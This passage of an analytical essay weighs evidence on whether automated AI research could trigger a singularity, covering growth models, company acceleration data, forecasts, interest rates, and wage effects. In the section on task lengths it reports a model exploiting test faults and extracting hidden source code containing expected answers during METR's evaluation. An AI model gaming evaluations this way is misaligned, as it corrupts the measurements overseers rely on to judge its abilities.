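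The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17, which comes from the falling price of running publicly available models. If Tadepalli had used that rate alone, the efficiency returns would be about 1.36. Hans Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is only 0.09. They found that training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 depended on training at large scale. Their estimate alone would put the returns at about 0.1, too low for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence, in which researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because computing was growing, and might look for others if computing were fixed.

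The capability estimate looks safer, but it depends on a small number of long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli fits the distribution of task lengths from one hour upwards instead of from four hours, the central estimate of capability returns falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

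The model's most important omission is any limit on computing for training and experiments. It includes only the chips that run AI researchers. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, an explosion could fail in many of the draws where both returns exceed 1. Two other omissions may lead the model to understate the chance of an explosion. It leaves people some share of the tasks at every stage, so it can't describe full automation. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient at judgement, although such an AI might change which ideas anyone tries.

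### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such fast and sustained growth would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied. That still seems a good reply to anyone confident of an explosion, because the intervals for both of Tadepalli's estimates of returns include 1. The argument is weaker against a tenfold speed-up in AI progress, because the 370-fold software improvement needed for that has a precedent. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, though staff and budgets grew over that period.

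Thorstad's second argument is that good ideas become harder to find. The later work accepts this, but with efficiency returns of 1.07, the AI workforce would grow about fast enough to compensate.

He also argues that bottlenecks could limit progress, because improving most parts of a system achieves little if one essential part stays the same. Tadepalli's capability returns suggest that AI is taking over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human tasks won't stop progress. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support opposite conclusions about whether experiments are a bottleneck.

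Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors can't shrink indefinitely, and chips need energy and money. This is a strong argument against endless growth in hardware, but a software explosion would happen on fixed hardware, so it depends on how much more the existing chips can do. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* argues that returns to software research should fall as AI approaches the theoretical limit of its chips. Returns could still stay high for a while if today's systems are far below that limit, but nobody knows how far below it they are.

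Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. The Epoch index fits this, because doubling the computing used for training adds only about 4.5 points. But the loop can work without intelligence doubling whenever computing does, as long as each point adds enough research, about 15 percent on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. They show that the result is the same whatever scale the index uses.

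Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis partly by arguing that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that a pattern within the human range is weak evidence about many further rounds of improvement. The later estimates don't remove this objection, because they too come from a short stretch of progress and apply to further rounds only if the same returns continue.

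### From AI progress to economic growth

AI research could accelerate sharply while most of the economy keeps growing at its usual pace. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving its own software. It might therefore improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

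*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the case for expecting faster growth. In standard growth models, doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output, because everyone can use the same ideas. Growth doesn't explode now because an economy can't turn its extra output into more people. If AI could do all human work, the economy could use that output to build chips that serve as additional workers, which would produce more output and more ideas.

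Most of the disagreement is about the word "all". The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that *weak links*, essential tasks that improve slowly, hold back the explosion, so growth speeds up only gradually.

Suppose, for example, that an economy has ten equally important tasks, with σ between them at 0.5. Let x be the amount done on each task. Total output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/x across the ten tasks. At the start every x is 1, so output is 1. AI then makes nine of the tasks a thousand times more productive, while people do the tenth as before. The average of 1/x is now (9 × 0.001 + 1)/10 = 0.1009, so output is 9.9. If AI improved the nine tasks a millionfold instead, output would still be just under 10. Doubling the tenth task, with the others at a thousand, would raise output to almost 20.

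A tenfold rise is very large, but over thirty years it means growth of about 8 percent a year. The workers who used to do the other nine tasks can also move to the tenth. If they all do, ten times as much of it gets done and output rises to about 92. The ceiling also rises whenever AI takes over part of the remaining work. Weak links therefore limit growth only while they last and while σ stays below 1.

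The same reasoning applies to science outside AI. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on what share of the research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A field that relies on long clinical trials could gain little from an AI that writes perfect code.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study how sectors improve each other. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even where a single loop would be too weak. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity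 within six years.

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone could do so together. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 percent per index point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6, where 1 would be enough for acceleration. If higher revenue and output paid for enough chips and data to add another 0.4, progress would accelerate. Nobody has measured these economic loops well, but AI companies already run a small version when they use revenue from better models to buy more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself after automation at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

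Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore largely about how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The hardware and economic loops also depend on permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A ban on new data centres would slow both loops but wouldn't stop a software loop.

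## How probable a singularity is

No company has fully automated AI research, so nobody has seen how that would affect the pace of progress. Estimates of the probability of a singularity therefore have to draw on measurements of partly automated research, forecasts, financial markets, and a good deal of judgement.

### Measurements inside the AI companies

Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads", which Chan and colleagues describe as completing research by itself with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index also doesn't measure the speed of research. If Claude led only the most routine quarter of it, the company might not get much faster.

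OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives self-reported figures on coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks. Their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent at launching them.

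Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much less reliable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff in informal polls put the productivity gain from the company's best internal model at about twelvefold. This was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

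OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer to one version of the question was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents raise output per person by about two thirds. This estimate is also hypothetical, but it is far below a twelvefold increase.

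### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress on a sustained basis. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. The report's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

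METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Under the central estimate, that share means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

The result depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which could partly explain the lower figure. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.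 This needn't contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster.

Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR did its own analysis to reach its estimate, but Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

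METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the models of mid-July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from them were low, but says they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace is not a singularity-type event. It fits two years of progress into one, whereas fitting three years into six months would take a sixfold pace. The pace might also double only once. Better assistants could make everyone at the company twice as fast, and the company could then stay at that speed unless the extra progress produced still better assistants quickly enough to raise the pace again.

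By Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, the loop sustains itself only if each index point raises research productivity by about 15 percent. The twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff would meet that threshold only if the gain came from fewer than about 18 index points. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above the starting model, and the newest internal models are presumably well beyond it. So the loop may still be too weak to sustain itself, even if the staff's most enthusiastic answers are taken literally.

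It could become strong enough soon. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. But the data on this acceleration cover only about a year, which is too short to distinguish continuing acceleration from a one-time increase.

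### Why task lengths have become hard to read

METR's best-known measure of task length is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its rapid doubling is a large part of the popular case for an early singularity. The measure was fairly easy to interpret until 2026.

The first problem was a shortage of long tasks. METR had added tasks in January, when it released a new version of the measurement (METR, 2026), but models soon caught up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are nearly fifteen months of progress apart.

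Cheating made the horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports results from a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of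 them useful. Choosing what to measure is part of AI research, so this is direct evidence that AI can't yet take over one of its tasks.

### Two sceptical readings

Naam thinks the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. Using the companies' own data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives figures 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI.

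Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The gap also depends on the choice of an 80 percent success rate. OpenAI's agents succeed 46 percent of the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50 percent horizon is probably around two hours, several times longer than 16 minutes. Real work seems to contain many short tasks that AI fails for reasons unrelated to their length.

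A constant gap by a factor of 33 would only delay automation by about twenty months, which is five doublings at one every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, forecasts that extrapolate the trend overestimate both the current level of automation and its speed. But four months is a short period, and the agents' success on the longer tasks rose substantially between March and October.

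Klainerman doubts that AI can produce the new ideas that an intelligence explosion would need. Today's systems optimise towards objectives that people supply, and he asks what objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares building self-improving AI to creating a living cell from simple chemicals. After seventy years of work, chemists can make many of the components, but reactions that succeed separately may fail together. He expects that humans will continue to make the major improvements in AI that require new ideas for the foreseeable future.

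If Klainerman is right, people will still have to supply the essential new ideas, which would limit the acceleration however fast everything else became. This fits METR's conclusion, as McCandlish reports it, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But the comparison with chemistry is imperfect, because the chemists have no working cell, whereas AI research is already a working process, with people in it, that AI can speed up one part at a time. A singularity-type event could also come from a very large number of improvements within the present framework, with people still involved, so Klainerman's argument counts more against endless acceleration than against a tenfold one.

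### What the forecasters were asked

Most published forecasts are about AGI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its latest results. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

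| Source | Sample and date | What the question asked | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 (not all got each question) | When can unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Same survey | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation? | 2050, if before 2100 |
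| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | When will a "weakly general" AI exist? | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | When will the first general AI system exist? | October 2032 |

The two AI Impacts answers are 69 years apart, although machines that could do every task more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. This gap, which comes from the wording alone, is larger than most people's disagreements about when such AI will arrive. The Metaculus dates are early partly because its questions are based on specific tests. The weak version includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game, and the stronger one includes assembling a model car. A system could pass all of these tests without making AI research any faster.

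The table's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80 percent probability, which implies only about a 40 percent probability of AGI by 2050. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

AI Impacts asked respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2023, slightly more than half chose "about even chance" or higher, and about three in ten chose one of the two "likely" options. These answers assume that AI does nearly all the research, so the likelihoods respondents chose still need to be multiplied by the probability that it does.

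More usefully, respondents to the 2022 survey estimated the probability that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answers were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. If such machines have a 50 percent chance of existing by 2047, multiplying gives about a 10 percent chance that they exist by then and the speed-up follows within two years, by 2049. Allowing thirty years gives 40 percent, but much of that would fall after 2050. Multiplying medians from separate surveys is crude, but it gives a rough idea of what these researchers' answers imply about a singularity.

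Interviews are better at showing why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This difference could reflect better information inside the companies or a culture that selects for people who believe in such growth.

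The sample can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited many through personal contacts or from earlier papers and workshops on self-improvement. They also told participants that in an intelligence explosion AI builds more advanced AI, each time "faster and better than the last time", until the process needs no human intervention. This definition sets no minimum for the speed-up and excludes an acceleration in which people are still needed.

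The AI Futures Project comes closest to forecasting a singularity directly. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, had AI surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The group presented this as a plausible path, though the authors' median dates were somewhat later, and it has since revised its forecasts. Judgments of the scenario now conflict. thezvi reads METR's doubling at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that its task lengths are more than a hundred times those in real work. Both could be right, because a scenario can be too early about either the pace of progress or how much work AI can do reliably, and too late about the other.

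Forecasters who follow the field closely have also made forecasts that were much too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Good and Vinge, who forecast the arrival of superhuman intelligence itself, expected it too early. A forecaster's success at predicting a benchmark is limited evidence about that arrival.

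### The test from interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have proposed using financial markets to check what investors expect. They first published the argument in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have less reason to save if they expect to be either vastly richer or dead soon. They would therefore lend less and borrow more, which should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

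The usual equation is

i = δ + θg,

where i is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, δ (delta) covers impatience and the yearly risk of death, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With δ at 1 percent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, it would be 31 percent.

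When Chow and his co-authors first wrote, long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2 percent. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years. They also looked at inflation-linked bonds from many countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect more growth.

The test is much better at ruling out confident expectations of a singularity than moderate ones. A bond that pays out once, in thirty years, shows why. If a singularity before then would make the payment almost worthless to the owner, who would be either very rich or dead, and the probability of that is p, the bond's price falls to 1 − p times what it would otherwise be. An interest rate that would have been 3 percent rises to about 3.4 percent if p is 0.1, 4.2 percent if it is 0.3, 5.4 percent if it is 0.5, and over 11 percent if it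 is 0.9.

If investors thought a singularity was 90 percent likely, the effect on long-term interest rates would be unmistakable, but an estimate of 10 percent would be hard to detect because government borrowing and central-bank policy can easily move those rates by 0.4 points. US real rates rose in the years after 2023, but that alone doesn't show that investors changed their estimate.

Critics also dispute the assumption about saving. Someone who expects AI to eliminate their wages may want to save more, to live on the returns later. A singularity that made the owners of capital rich and everyone else anxious could lower interest rates. Traders might also be wrong, and an investor who knew better would struggle to profit from a bet that pays out decades later or after a catastrophe.

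In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the standard theory, this means investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less probable. It could also mean the standard theory leaves out how people would prepare for AI.

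The interest-rate test applies only to a singularity that changes people's consumption or survival. An intelligence explosion that stayed inside AI research for years might barely affect interest rates. Low rates are therefore moderate evidence that an early, economy-wide singularity is not widely expected, but very little evidence about a software intelligence explosion.

### Multiplying the steps

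One way to estimate the probability of a singularity is to divide it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that AI automates AI research by 2040 with probability 0.7. Given that, an intelligence explosion follows with probability 0.4, and given both, it transforms society with probability 0.6. The product is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17. Someone who instead assigns 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 gets about 0.38, which is more than twice as high, even though no step differs by more than 0.2.

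The words "given that" are easy to overlook. Suppose there are two equally probable kinds of world. In the first, AI research is easy to automate and responds well to extra effort, so the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.8. In the second, they are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.4. The averages for the three steps are again 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.17. But the probability of all three steps is 0.53 in the first world and 0.02 in the second, so the correct answer is their average, about 0.28. It is higher because if AI does automate its own research, we are probably in the first world, where the later steps are more probable too.

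A chain also omits other routes to a singularity. Faster chips or an economy-wide feedback loop could produce one even if AI software research never became fully automatic. If such routes have a 5 percent chance of succeeding whenever the main chain fails, the overall probability rises from 0.17 to 0.21.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls neglecting these points the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages and gives each a modest probability. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, Trump's chance came to about 2 percent. But a candidate who survives the first stages has shown strengths that help him survive the rest.

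People make the opposite mistake at least as often. A detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail is another thing that has to be true. Someone who finds the whole path to a singularity convincing may not have noticed that it requires several separate successes. It still makes sense to multiply the probabilities, but the fallacy is a reason to re-estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened, and to check the answer by listing what would have to be true for *no* singularity to occur.

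The shares from simulations need similar care. Tadepalli's 49 percent, from the previous section, is the probability of an explosion only if his model is right. Suppose a reader thinks the model has a 0.5 probability of being roughly right, and that an explosion has a 0.25 probability if the model omits something important, such as computing for experiments. The reader's credence in an explosion is then 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.37. Li and colleagues' 74 percent needs the same adjustment.

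New measurements should change a credence according to how much more probable they are under one hypothesis than another. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.3 in a singularity and thinks METR's doubling was twice as probable in a world heading for one as in a world that isn't. The odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, and the credence rises to 0.46. If the doubling was only 1.2 times as probable, because a single step up would look much the same, the credence rises to 0.34.

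It would be wrong to repeat the first update for the 26 percent index, the staff polls and OpenAI's success rates, because these measurements largely reflect one fact, that AI got much better at research tasks during 2026. Treating them as independent would mean doubling the odds four times, which would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.87. The forecasts aren't independent of them either, since forecasters look at the same charts.

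### A defensible range

The ranges below are judgements, with the dates and definitions fixed so that they can turn out wrong.

| Event | By the end of 2030 | Before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite growth in finite time | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Singularity-type event, including one confined to AI research | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Singularity-type event that also transforms the whole economy | Up to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.45 |

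The range of 0.2 to 0.6 comes from multiplying two estimated probabilities. The probability that AI will be able to do nearly all AI research before 2050 seems to be between 0.6 and 0.9. The expert panel's implied 40 percent is lower, but it refers to AI that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, not only in AI research. If AI can do nearly all AI research, the probability of an intelligence explosion seems to be about 0.35 to 0.65. Estimates of returns to research are close to the threshold for an explosion, the evidence on computing bottlenecks supports both sides, and better hardware could help cause an explosion if better software alone is not enough. Multiplying the two low values gives 0.21, and multiplying the two high values gives 0.59.

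An estimate well below 0.2 requires a strong reason to expect one particular obstacle to hold for more than two decades. Klainerman's doubts about new ideas could be such a reason, as could firm evidence that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An estimate well above 0.6 requires confidence both that full automation will arrive and that it will accelerate progress. Confidence that it will arrive is easier to defend after the measurements of 2026 than it was a year earlier, but whether it will accelerate progress still depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

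The 2030 figures are lower because the same steps have to happen within about four years. The economy-wide figures are lower again because mines, factories, laws and hospitals would also have to change quickly. If the explosion happens, I would put the probability of that before 2050 at between 0.5 and 0.75.

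## What follows for work, with and without a singularity

Based on the ranges above, a singularity will probably not transform the whole economy before 2050, so what happens to jobs without one matters at least as much as what happens with one. The evidence about jobs without a singularity is also better, because some of it comes from payroll data and surveys instead of models.

### If AI levels off

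AI would still change jobs if its abilities plateaued, since most businesses don't use it yet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because companies had to reorganise to use them well. They expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking it. Their argument doesn't require AI to stop improving, so it applies to gradual automation as well as to a plateau.

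Adoption figures are consistent with this so far. Goldman Sachs estimates from a Census Bureau survey that 25 percent of American business establishments use AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures aren't directly comparable.

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records up to June 2026 and finds no general loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Roughly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, where employment in this age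 group rose by about 10 percent, while it fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed ones.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace human tasks, and among young people whose work relies on knowledge that textbooks can teach. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The pattern remains after excluding technology firms and allowing for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks after allowing for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in this payroll sample than in national surveys. For these reasons, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

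Studies of other countries conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes two. Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14 percent since 2022, while total employment in the most exposed occupations had grown slightly. The EU agency Eurofound found that hiring of young people had slowed across the bloc, but by about the same proportion as for people aged 30 to 49. In Canada, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for young workers in a monthly survey fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could replace people. If AI were the main cause, the larger drop should have been in the jobs where it could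 replace people.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. This is compatible with the 19 percent gap, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a hotel manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment.

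People who lose a job exposed to AI seem to have a harder time finding another. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis in which workers laid off from such jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find new work. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. The delay was about five weeks for those aged 35 or over and three for younger people.

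Layoff announcements are much weaker evidence. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's abilities didn't rise and fall like that, so the count probably depends a good deal on how employers choose to explain their decisions. If AI stopped improving now, I would expect some careers to become harder to enter, increasingly so as more businesses adopted AI, but I wouldn't expect a general shortage of work.

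### The race between automation and capital

If AI keeps improving, past data become a less reliable guide to wages, and economists have to rely on models. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computing, and people do the rest. On any task machines can do, one unit of capital (machines, computers, buildings) does as much as one worker. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another.

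Automation then has two effects on wages. It raises output by letting plentiful machines take over work from scarce workers, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's labor less valuable. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to an economy with nine units of capital for every worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Units are set so that a worker with no machines produces 1.

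| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Wages more than quadruple at first, then fall back to their starting level by the time 90 percent of tasks are automated, even though the rest still require people. At that point, there is as much capital for each automated task as there is labour for each human one, so a worker is no scarcer than a machine and earns the same.

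More capital postpones this. With 18 units per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90 percent automation is 3.3, about what it was at 80 percent with nine units. Doubling the capital therefore roughly offsets automating half of the remaining human work. Wages depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation, but if automation reaches 100 percent, the wage is 1 however much capital there is.

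Long-run wages also depend on the speed of automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow by 2 percent a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year. They grow fastest, at 18 percent, if that share shrinks by 9 percent a year. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, capital can't accumulate fast enough to keep up, and wages fall to the cost of using machines for the same work. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show that faster automation can raise wage growth up to a point, and that wages can collapse if automation is too fast.

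Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | People's share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Grow at about the historical rate |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before full automation |
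| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |

In the paper's calibration, a collapse leaves workers with a little over a third of their starting wage. The collapse happens in both the 5-year and 20-year scenarios, so it doesn't require a singularity.

In one extension of the model, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Capital then can't accumulate fast enough, and wages eventually fall even under business as usual. In another extension, AI automates research too, and better technology raises the productivity of both workers and machines. If that feedback is strong enough for output to become infinite in finite time, wages become infinite too, although labour's share of income still falls. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to limit growth eventually, but in this model a singularity could still be better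 for wages than full automation with no acceleration.

### What a worker is worth once machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks where wages settle in the long run. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can replicate every kind of human work, including physical work through computer-controlled machines, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

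He then separates *bottleneck work*, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary work*, which doesn't. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, food, science and national security. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

Restrepo proves that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its value would rise until it was worth using computers for it. For the same reason, trade theory doesn't support the common reassurance that people will always keep the tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest. The theory implies that people can gain from trading with machines, but not that any essential work will be left to them.

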